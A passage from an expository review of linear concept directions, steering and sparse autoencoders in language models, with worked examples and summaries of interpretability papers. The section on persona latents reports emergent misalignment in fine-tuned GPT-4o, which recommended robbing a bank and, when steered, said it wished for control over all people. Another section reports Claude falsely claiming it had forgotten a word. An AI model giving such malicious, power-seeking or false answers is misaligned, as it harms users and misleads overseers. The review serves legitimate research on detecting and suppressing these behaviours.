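If the differences for all such pairs are parallel, a single direction can be used to measure gender for every pair, so the subspace property gives a linear measurement. Park and colleagues prove this for any concept that a pair of tokens can express.

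Adding a vector s to x changes the log ratio of "queen" to "king" by s · (u_queen − u_king), which should be positive to shift the output toward "queen". To change gender alone, s should also have a dot product of zero with the corresponding difference for every other concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable, for example, because English and French each have separate words for a king and a queen.

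Four words in two dimensions show how the two directions come apart. Let the output vectors be

king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), roi = (0.6, 0.8), reine = (1.6, 0.8)

The difference for gender is (1, 0) in both languages, and the difference for French is (0.6, 0.8) for both genders, so each concept has a consistent reading direction. Adding the reading direction for gender, (1, 0), to the activation raises the log ratio of queen to king by 1, as intended, but also raises the log ratio of roi to king by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the first ratio by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. This vector, which changes only gender, is 37 degrees away from the reading direction for gender.

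This is the difference between a filter and a pattern that Haufe and colleagues described for brain recordings. In the last layer of a language model, the filter comes from the output vectors and the pattern is the vector to add.

### The causal inner product

Training does not determine the angle between two output vectors. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix and make the compensating change to the activations, all the dot products x · u_y stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. In the four-word example, such a change could make the directions for gender and French perpendicular or nearly parallel without changing any prediction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, each with a different definition of which representations are equivalent.

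Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing a measure of angle, or inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product. To find one without listing every concept, they assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells you nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Several inner products then meet the requirement, and they use the simplest:

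⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v

Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. It records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Its inverse converts a reading direction r into a steering vector s = Cov⁻¹ r. For the four words, Cov has the rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16). Applying Cov⁻¹ to the reading direction (1, 0) gives (4, −3), which is four times the vector (1, −0.75) found by hand.

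They tested the theory on LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as verb tense, capitalization, and French versus Spanish. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between matched words aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The French–Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, also separated the model's activations on French Wikipedia passages from those on Spanish ones, while the male–female direction did not.

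The steering test added the vector for female to the last-layer activation on prompts such as "Long live the". As the vector's strength rose from 0 to 0.4, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" fell out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" barely changed, so the vector changed gender without affecting capitalization. This is the experiment's most direct support for the idea that adding a vector can change one concept.

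The finding that unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular is weaker support, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the reported geometry appears practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that the method relies on pairs of single tokens, which excludes complex concepts and those that depend on context. The method also doesn't fit a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite word.

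### Why readable does not mean steerable

Even a perfect reading direction can be the wrong vector to add, as the example of the four words showed. Probes have a further problem because concepts are correlated in the ordinary text they learn from. If French texts in the training set were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could use signs of a male subject as evidence. This would improve its predictions, but adding its direction to an activation could also make the text more male. Directions computed from matched word pairs avoid this problem, so Park and colleagues regard them as a kind of ideal probe.

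A probe can also succeed when no consistent difference separates the two classes. For example, two English texts might be at (0, 0) and (0, 5), and their French translations at (1, 3) and (1, −2). A probe can identify the language without error from the first coordinate. But the first translation requires adding (1, 3) and the second (1, −7), so no single vector turns each text into its translation. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, where probes often separate classes but this doesn't guarantee directions suitable for manipulation.

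Finally, the model may not use the information a probe reads. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a representation contains a concept and whether later computation relies on it. A probe tests only whether the concept is present. To test whether the model relies on it, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Similarly, a label based on the texts that activate an SAE latent is evidence about what the latent responds to, but doesn't establish how its column affects the output.

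### Why training might produce directions

Jiang and colleagues tried to explain why next-token prediction would give concepts directions. In their model, a list of yes-or-no concepts underlies all text. Each token has a definite value for every concept. For example, "king" is royal and male. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The network has one vector f(d) for each context d and one vector g(c) for each combination c of concept values, and it predicts the next token from the dot products of f(d) with the vectors g(c).

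Their first result covers contexts that leave a concept open. Suppose that in all such contexts the network has learned the same odds for the concept, whatever the other concepts are. If the odds of male to female are even, then

f(d) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = f(d) · (g(man) − g(woman)) = log 1 = 0

for every context d that doesn't fix gender. As in the word-count argument, differences that agree on all of these dot products must match, at least within the space that those context vectors span. This condition holds if the concepts are independent of one another. In real text they seldom are.

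The second result concerns contexts that do fix the concept, and here the argument turns on gradient descent. After "She is a", the probability of "king" relative to "queen" should be zero. Let v = g(queen) − g(king), and let x_F and x_M be the vectors for "She is a" and "He is a". The part of the loss that concerns gender is then roughly

exp(−x_F · v) + exp(x_M · v)

No finite v brings this to zero, so v keeps growing. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of x_F to v and subtracts a multiple of x_M. These steps eventually outweigh the initial v, whose direction converges to the one that best separates the two contexts. The difference g(woman) − g(man) has to separate the same two contexts, so it converges to the same direction. Many other solutions would predict equally well, but gradient descent tends toward the one in which the differences are parallel, a tendency called its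 implicit bias.

If the context vectors are trained at the same time, Jiang and colleagues prove that x_F − x_M aligns with v as well, so the same direction can be used to read gender and to add it. The proof assumes that the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions. The result may also explain why ordinary cosine similarity works as well as it does in language models, even though the prediction objective does not determine the angles between vectors.

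In simulations with three to seven concepts that depended on one another at random, differences for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1, so linearity held even when the independence assumption failed. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the French–Spanish word direction than with directions for unrelated concepts. The cosines were well below those in the simulations, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap partly to abstract concepts needing more than one dimension.

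The theory simplifies heavily by treating every concept as binary and assuming that a context affects the next token only through the concepts it fixes. The full set of theorems also assumes a token for every combination of concept values. With 15 concepts, that would take 32,768 tokens, more than LLaMA-2's vocabulary contains, though linearity persisted in simulations with some combinations missing. The proofs about gradient descent cover only the part of the loss that concerns one concept. The theory also models the network as a table of vectors that training can move freely, which leaves out the transformer's layers.

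That last simplification matters most for SAEs. Jiang and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, prove results about the last layer, where dot products with output vectors determine the prediction. But researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude 3 Sonnet. Linear structure also tends to be clearest there in experiments. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six properties, including truthfulness and refusal, in which probes and steering vectors worked best at layer 15 of 28. They list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

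Word counts may still help explain why some concepts are directions. Another study in the survey reported that, in two language models, a linear map could get from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. Such maps tended to exist for relations whose words often occurred together in the training text. This is a correlation, but it suggests that being common makes a concept more likely to have a usable direction.

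### The case for adding a column

In July 2024, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, explained what he meant by a linear representation using two tenets, which Hewitt quotes to dispute them. The first is composition as addition. For example, a model represents informal feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is more strongly present. Olah adds that length may instead reflect the model's confidence. When a text seems to be about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the Monday vector tends to be shorter. Steering with more of that vector might then make the model more confident that the day is Monday, without making the text any more about Mondays.

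Together, the tenets amount to the equation z = Ac. Written out, with aₖ for column k of A, it is

z = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃a₃ + …

The plus signs express the first tenet, and the multipliers cₖ express the second. Adding λaₖ to the sum therefore changes c to c + λeₖ, which increases concept k by λ and leaves the other concepts unchanged. Joshi and colleagues use this step to derive a result about steering from one about recovering concepts. The columns of A are vectors to add, like s in the four-word example, which is another reason to compare them with an SAE's decoder columns rather than its reading directions.

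The algebra takes one line, but applying it to a real SAE requires three things.

Steering requires linearity over the whole range used, so the equation has to hold for the steered list c + λeₖ as well as for the original c. Ordinary texts provide evidence only for the values that concepts take in them, and Park and colleagues' steering experiment stopped at a strength of 0.4 on their scale. Templeton and colleagues went up to ten times a latent's highest natural value, where neither kind of evidence applies.

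Each concept must be one-dimensional, with a single number cₖ and a single column. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "a day later". *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which sets out a recent version of the hypothesis, allows a human concept to correspond to several directions. Adding one of these directions would change only part of the concept.

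**A learned column equal to aₖ, up to scale.** If the SAE's column is 0.5aₖ, steering still works and just needs twice the strength. Because the scale is unknown, researchers typically find the strength by trial, or measure how far the concept's value moves between matched texts. A mixture is a different matter. If the column is 0.9aₖ + 0.4aⱼ, adding α units of it gives

A(c + 0.9αeₖ + 0.4αeⱼ)

and concept j changes along with concept k at every strength. No choice of α can separate them, and ordinary SAE training carries no guarantee against such mixtures.

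## The view that decoder columns are the model's own concept directions

Steering with an ordinary SAE comes with no guarantee, but there is an argument for trusting its decoder columns. An SAE's loss doesn't include the model's output, yet adding a column to the activations often changes the output in a way that matches the column's label. That would be a strange coincidence if the SAE had cut activations into arbitrary pieces. On the most confident view of steering, it happens because the model already used those directions for those concepts, and the SAE found them.

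### Finding concepts nobody listed

Templeton and colleagues see two advantages over vectors made from contrasting prompts. First, once an SAE is trained, finding a relevant column usually takes only a prompt or two, while a contrast needs its own set of examples for every concept. Second, an SAE can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. In their example, researchers studying the Othello model at first assumed that its activations would represent pieces as black or white, and an SAE would not have required that assumption.

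The method first drew wide attention with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a very small, one-layer transformer. They focused on latents whose concepts amounted to a set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, because these are easy to check. Other latents helped predict common nouns, such as a biology noun after "the" in a biology text. A one-layer model learns little about the world, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model that people used.

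Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. Their three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The share of dead latents was 2 percent in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

These latents were not just copies of the model's neurons. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, also wrote descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were much more accurate for the latents.

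### The Golden Gate Bridge

To find a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues ran the bridge's name through the model and looked at which latents were most active on the word "Bridge". The most active one responded to the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

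Before steering with the top latent, they checked what activated it. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. It was the most active latent, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Russian, Korean and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

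Anthropic then clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours in May 2024. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", partly because of the bridge's "striking orange color".

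This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because the label came from texts about the bridge, while the test used prompts about pocket money and pelicans, on which the latent would normally be inactive. A prediction based on the label could therefore easily have failed. A random vector of the same length would almost certainly not have made a model talk about one particular bridge, so the column must lie at least partly along a direction that later layers process as related to the bridge.

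### A latent for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for concepts more abstract than the bridge, which is a single named object. One of these latents was for errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in a set of English directions. It was not a typo detector, since it also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs.

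Steering with the latent worked in both directions. Given a correct function for adding two numbers, Claude normally returned 3 for 1 and 2, but with the latent clamped to three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message. Given the function with the misspelled variable, Claude normally predicted an error, but with the latent clamped to minus five times its maximum, it returned 3, as if the spelling were correct. When the prompt ended by inviting the model to write another line of code, the same negative clamp led it to rewrite the function without the mistake, though this depended on the details of the prompt. We would expect one column to have these opposite effects if z = Ac.

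Another experiment shows that searching without a list of concepts can find ones that researchers might not have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, although a transformer can't delete a word from its context. Among the latents active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

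Templeton and colleagues also compared columns with simple contrast vectors. They chose seven latents that had already steered successfully and that they could find from one or two positive and negative examples. For each latent, they used the same sort of examples to build a contrast vector, subtracting the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. The contrast vector worked about as well as the column in two cases, and only the column steered usefully in the other five. The test favored the SAE because its columns were already known to work and the contrast vectors came from only a handful of texts. Templeton and colleagues say that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, a possibility that later benchmarks examined.

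### Persona latents in misaligned models

OpenAI produced the most practical result for this view. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. After being trained on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

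Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for the cause. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before chat training, and gave it 2.1 million latents. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 open-ended prompts, and compute how much each latent's average value rose after fine-tuning.
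2. Take the 1,000 latents that rose most, and steer the original model with each one at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation.
3. Keep the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, and try each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75.
4. Compare them at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10 percent or less.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers labeled it "toxic persona". Adding its decoder column to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comic villain. When a prompt offered it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the column made the misaligned models less malicious, though by different amounts. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely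 suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

The increase in the same latent's activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activation rose substantially even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning on bad car advice would activate the toxic persona column. They steered the original model with the column and measured its loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening this direction is therefore one way for fine-tuning on incorrect advice to reduce the loss, even without any other change to the model. This result links the column to the training that caused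 the behavior, which steered answers alone could not do.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined latents whose values had fallen. The latent whose value fell most was active on explanatory and instructional writing and, in chats, on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding its decoder column at a strength of 0.4 brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned model. Other columns that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

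*DSPA* (2026) steers latents to bring a model's answers closer to human preferences without training the model's weights. It computes a map from the latents active on a prompt to latents that control the response, so different prompts lead to different interventions. Also in 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen found that, with a better labeling method, SAE columns could steer about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

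### Is the effect confined to one concept?

These experiments leave little doubt that some columns have strong, recognizable effects. The claim that columns are the model's own concept directions also implies that adding one should leave other concepts unchanged.

A model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge will mention bridges whether or not the steering also changed something else, so checking for bridges can't detect side effects. The mixed column from the previous section, 0.9aₖ + 0.4aⱼ, would easily pass that test. Templeton and colleagues mostly compared one steered answer with one ordinary answer and didn't systematically measure unrelated concepts, but some side effects were still visible. When they clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself as a "deplorable bot". OpenAI reports that answers steered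 strongly enough to be misaligned are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly, and calls adding a single vector something of a "blunt instrument". Anthropic had described the Golden Gate demonstration as a "precise, surgical change". That is a fair description of the intervention, which altered one latent, but the effect was broader, since the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions.

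Wang and colleagues came closer to testing selectivity, because they scored several kinds of misbehavior separately. The toxic persona column increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a column for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. This is evidence that columns differ in their effects. However, they scored only bad behavior, so their results leave open whether steering also changed the model's vocabulary, its knowledge of geography or its willingness to write in French.

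Successful steering doesn't identify the column's concept, either. The ten columns that did most to repair misaligned models included one for sad news, such as grief-filled notices, and one for quotations in official announcements. The sad-news column presumably doesn't represent GPT-4o's concept of good behavior. A somber or official tone may just be hard to combine with playing a villain. In the experiment with the forgotten word, clamping a latent for internal conflict produced a truthful answer, and so did clamping one for openness and honesty. If two columns with different labels produce the same change, we can't infer from the change alone which concept either one represents.

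Steering with the toxic persona column brings in cruelty, sexism and a desire for power all at once. It is reasonable to defend this as a single concept, since villains in fiction often have these traits together and a model could well store the whole character as one. But if the concept is defined as whatever the column does, no side effect can count against the claim that the column is the model's own concept direction. To test that claim, researchers have to say in advance which changes they expect from the label, then measure what else changes.

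Another difficulty is that the columns depend on the size of the dictionary. The SAE with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, which was replaced by two in the SAE with 4 million and by eleven in the largest. The new columns pointed in similar directions to the old one but stood for more specific concepts. Perhaps the model represents both the city and its particular aspects, and each dictionary captures some of what the model represents. But steering toward San Francisco might work with any of these columns, so success would not show which of them, if any, the model uses.

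Templeton and colleagues also found that they usually had to clamp a latent beyond its natural range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related latents together, while they were changing only one. If so, a single column often captures only part of what the model represents when the concept appears in ordinary text.

### How many columns steer?

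Even a perfectly selective column would be little evidence about the millions of others. Templeton and colleagues drew latents at random to test whether they were easier to interpret than neurons, but they didn't choose the latents for their steering demonstrations at random. They say they selected the first few examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because they were straightforward to interpret.

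Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 latents, about one in 2,100, chosen because fine-tuning had raised their activations. They then kept 40 and described the ten with the strongest effects. This is a sensible way to find the cause of a behavior, but it doesn't estimate how often a typical column does what its label suggests. Even if only one column in a thousand steered well, an SAE of this size would still have about 2,000 columns that could be used as successful demonstrations.

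### Discovery first, steering as a check

People who hold this view can reply that such criticism mistakes the purpose of the experiments. Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that latents have the effects they expected, not to build the best steering method. They expect SAEs to be most valuable for finding useful abstractions that nobody specified beforehand. Steering then provides a causal check on the latents found, since a latent can respond to a property of text without influencing what the model does.

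For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that most columns are untested, because a researcher can test the ones that look relevant. The persona latents are the best example. Wang and colleagues say they immediately got hypotheses to test from the SAE and made faster progress with it than with simpler ways of finding directions.

Their search was easier because they already had prompts that brought out the misbehavior. To see how much this helped, they ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, but two of the ten most influential latents fell outside the top 1,000. Finding out which latents mattered still required steering with them on prompts that measured misalignment. Wang and colleagues add that their case was also relatively easy because the fine-tuning was brief,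 the change in behavior was large, and another model could readily detect it.

The reply is a persuasive defense of SAEs, but it doesn't require decoder columns to be the model's own concept directions. A column 30 degrees from the model's direction for a concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with it. Its label might be accurate and its steering effect easy to recognize, so it could lead a researcher to the right hypothesis, but steering with it would still disturb other concepts. Successful discovery therefore shows only that columns are good clues to what a model represents.

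Templeton and colleagues are cautious about the stronger claim. They call the theory of superposition useful but not thoroughly tested, and say some concepts may need more than one dimension. They think their dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude too small. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, and extracting everything from every layer with their methods would take more computing power than training the model did. They also warn that a model may spread a concept across layers, in which case an SAE trained on one layer can't fully capture it.

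The most basic difficulty is that researchers have no list of the model's true concepts to compare with the decoder columns. They use the training loss as a proxy for interpretability, but they don't know how to tell whether it strikes the right balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. When a larger SAE has a lower loss, that doesn't establish that its columns are closer to the directions the model uses.

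## The view that a column needs a recovery guarantee

Nobody can check an SAE's columns against a list of the true concepts, so some researchers try to prove that, under stated conditions, training must find the right columns. A method is identifiable if enough data determines the true factors up to their order and scale, which don't matter for steering. Joshi and colleagues argue that reliable steering requires identifiability. In an ordinary SAE, the wrong columns sometimes have a lower loss than the right ones.

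### How a merged column lowers the loss

Let a₁ and a₂ be two concept directions of length 1, at right angles. Every text contains at least one of the two concepts, always at strength c, and a share p of texts contains both. If the SAE has one column for each concept, it rebuilds every activation exactly. The L1 norm of the code is c for a text with one concept and 2c for a text with both, so the average is

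(1 − p)c + p · 2c = c(1 + p)

Now add a third column of length 1 that points halfway between the two:

m = (a₁ + a₂)/√2

A text with both concepts has the activation ca₁ + ca₂, which equals √2c · m. The SAE can therefore rebuild it from the third column alone, with an L1 norm of 1.41c instead of 2c. The average falls to

c(1 + (√2 − 1)p)

At p = 0.5, that is 1.21c, compared with 1.5c for separate columns. The average number of active latents also falls, from 1.5 to 1, and the reconstruction is perfect either way. So the merged column makes the code sparser, but adding α units of it to an activation raises both concepts by 0.71α, even if someone wanted only the first.

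The saving exists at any p above zero, so the concepts don't have to be correlated. The size of the dictionary limits merging. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs, and an SAE with a few spare columns saves the most by using them for the pairs that occur together most often.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tried to demonstrate this kind of merging in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. A reader worked through the math of their first dataset and objected that its true features weren't the ones they had named. In the comments on the post, a co-author agreed and conceded that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. So even in a toy model built for this purpose, the true directions were settled only after a discussion.

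An SAE with too few columns can also mix concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the column matched one of them. When the second occurred only with the first, the column's component along the second was about a quarter of its component along the first. When the two occurred together less often than chance would predict, the column's component along the second was negative, so steering toward the first would have suppressed the second.

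Here the column mixes concepts because doing so lowers the reconstruction error. In one case that Chanin and colleagues analyze, 30 percent of inputs contain the first concept alone and 10 percent contain both. The best single column is about 0.96a₁ + 0.29a₂, which has an average squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a₁ itself. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as a pure one would be. In the tests with correlated concepts, the SAE recovered both concepts when it had as many latents as concepts.

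Recovery also depends on the number of active latents. In a toy model with five concepts, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) limited the SAE to 1.8 active latents per input when the data contained two concepts on average. The columns mixed in a positive amount of a positively correlated concept and a negative amount of a negatively correlated one, but there was no mixing when the concepts were uncorrelated.

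Researchers can't give an SAE exactly the right number of columns, because nobody knows how many concepts a language model has. To look for mixing in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to ones already trained on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and continued training. The old columns should have stayed where they were if they were pure, but they moved along the directions of the new columns by more than chance would explain. This happened at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the largest.

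### What dictionary learning can guarantee

The equation z = Ac can't settle the matter by itself. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out, any invertible matrix M gives another solution that fits equally well:

z = Ac = (AM)(M⁻¹c)

The columns of AM are mixtures of the true columns, and M⁻¹c is the corresponding code. Sparsity is supposed to rule out such mixed dictionaries, since they usually need more active latents. Mathematicians who work on dictionary learning have found conditions under which sparsity does rule them out.

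One condition is incoherence, which requires that no two columns have a large cosine, positive or negative. Restricted isometry is a more general version that covers larger groups of columns. It requires that, for every code h with at most s active entries,

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Ah‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for some small δ. In words, turning a sparse code into an activation barely changes its length. If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a code that A shrinks to zero, which the condition forbids. (The difference between two codes with k active entries can have 2k, so s has to be at least 2k.)

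For codes with two active entries, δ is the absolute value of the cosine between the columns. If the cosine is 0.9, the code (1, −1), which represents one unit more of the first concept and one less of the second, has a squared length of 2, but the activation it produces has a squared length of only 0.2. A small reconstruction error could therefore hide the difference between a text about one concept and a text about the other.

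Recovery requires only modest sparsity. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, if directions are chosen at random, about 920 dimensions are enough to recover which 100 of a million concepts are active. Many language models have activations several times as wide. This figure applies when the dictionary is known and the recovery method can be non-linear. A method limited to weighted sums of the activation's entries would need about 20,000 dimensions.

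Learning the dictionary as well requires varied data. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two SAEs trained separately will have nearly the same columns and codes if no two latents are always active together, the latents' values vary freely, reconstruction error is low, and a relaxed form of restricted isometry holds, which covers only combinations of latents that actually occur. They chose agreement between training runs because they can measure it without knowing the true concepts. But it is only a minimum requirement, since every run could find the same merged column.

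Other theorems are about the true concepts, but they require strong conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that data can determine the concepts even if their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. Among other conditions, it limits how many concepts each data point contains, and it identifies the smallest set of concepts that accounts for the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE fully recovers the concepts when they are so sparse that almost every activation contains only one. The example of three columns in a plane fits this result, since the SAE rebuilt 2a₁ exactly but halved a₁ + a₂. Real SAEs, however, use dozens or hundreds of latents per token.

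Joshi and colleagues argue that language models violate the classical conditions because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. Their objection does not distinguish between two kinds of correlation, either of which could leave an SAE with mixed columns. If the two concepts have similar directions, restricted isometry fails, as it did with the cosine of 0.9. If they merely tend to occur in the same texts, their directions may still be at right angles, and restricted isometry can hold. But few texts then contain one concept without the other, so training provides little evidence for separating them.

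### What a one-step encoder can't do

Even when only one sparse code fits an activation, an SAE's encoder may not find it. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each activation, over many steps, while an SAE's encoder computes the code in a single step. This shortcut is called amortization because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the activations it later processes. The resulting loss in accuracy is called the amortization gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

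O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard encoder can't reach zero when concepts outnumber dimensions and at least two can occur together. The three columns in a plane are enough to follow the proof. The argument for the first latent's reading direction r₁ takes three steps:

1. A text with one unit of the first concept alone must give the first latent a value of 1, so r₁ · a₁ = 1.
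2. A text with one unit each of the first two concepts must also give it a value of 1. Since r₁ · (a₁ + a₂) = 1 + r₁ · a₂, the dot product r₁ · a₂ must be zero. The same argument with the third concept gives r₁ · a₃ = 0.
3. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both a₂ and a₃, and its dot product with a₁ is 0 instead of 1.

The improved reading direction from the earlier example, (1, 0.58), reads a₁ + a₂ correctly but returns zero for a₁ + a₃, which also contains a full unit of the first concept. The input still has a unique correct code with no negative values and at most two active latents, because every point in the plane lies either on a column or between two neighboring ones. The general proof replaces the last step with a count of dimensions. Reading N concepts perfectly requires N independent readings, which an activation with fewer than N dimensions can't provide.

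The theorem is a worst-case result. It implies only that some sparse codes will come out wrong, and O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work proved one-step encoders can succeed with high probability on typical data. The theorem also concerns codes, while steering by addition uses only the columns.

However, the columns depend on the codes during training, because the decoder learns to reconstruct activations from the encoder's output. In artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding and an SAE with a multilayer encoder both recovered the true dictionary about 10 percent better than a standard SAE. In their test on GPT-2 small, descriptions of the multilayer encoder's latents predicted the latents' activity with a median score of 0.83 out of 1, compared with about 0.6 for the standard SAE. These scores evaluate the descriptions, and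 the researchers didn't steer with the columns.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, using artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. An iterative search method recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size when given the true dictionary, but did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder when given the SAE's learned dictionary. The main problem was therefore the learned dictionary's columns, many of which pointed in substantially wrong directions. These errors matter more for steering than a poor encoder would, because steering uses the columns directly.

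Classical dictionary learning found better columns than the SAEs in small problems, but with 5,000 concepts its columns had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. A better encoder doesn't reliably fix this either. Nelson and colleagues gave an SAE an encoder that refines its code over five steps. Separate training runs agreed almost perfectly on artificial data, but on activations from Pythia-160M they agreed less than with a one-step encoder, even though the reconstruction error was lower.

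### Training on differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues change what the autoencoder is trained on and leave the dictionary's geometry mostly unchanged. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) receives the difference between the activations of two texts. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each description involves five concepts, but only three differ. The shape and the object are the same in both, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels them.

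Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one training pair, and let A_V contain only their columns. The difference between two activations is then

z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c) = A_V δ

where δ lists how much each concept in V changes. A concept that never changes within a pair drops out of the equation, even if it varies from one pair to the next. With more concepts than dimensions, z alone doesn't determine c, but the training pairs reduce the problem to the concepts in V.

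The SSAE has a linear encoder and a linear decoder, each with a bias, and one latent for each concept in V. It has no ReLU, so a latent can be negative, as it should be when a pair goes from French to English instead of English to French. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstructed differences while keeping the average number of active latents at or below a limit β.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

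1. **Linearity.** Activations follow z = Ac.
2. **Distinguishable changes.** No two different values of δ give the same difference in activations. V therefore can't contain more concepts than an activation has dimensions.
3. **Changes that span the space.** The concepts in V don't always change in a fixed proportion. If formality always rose by exactly twice as much as French, the data would contain one direction of change instead of two.
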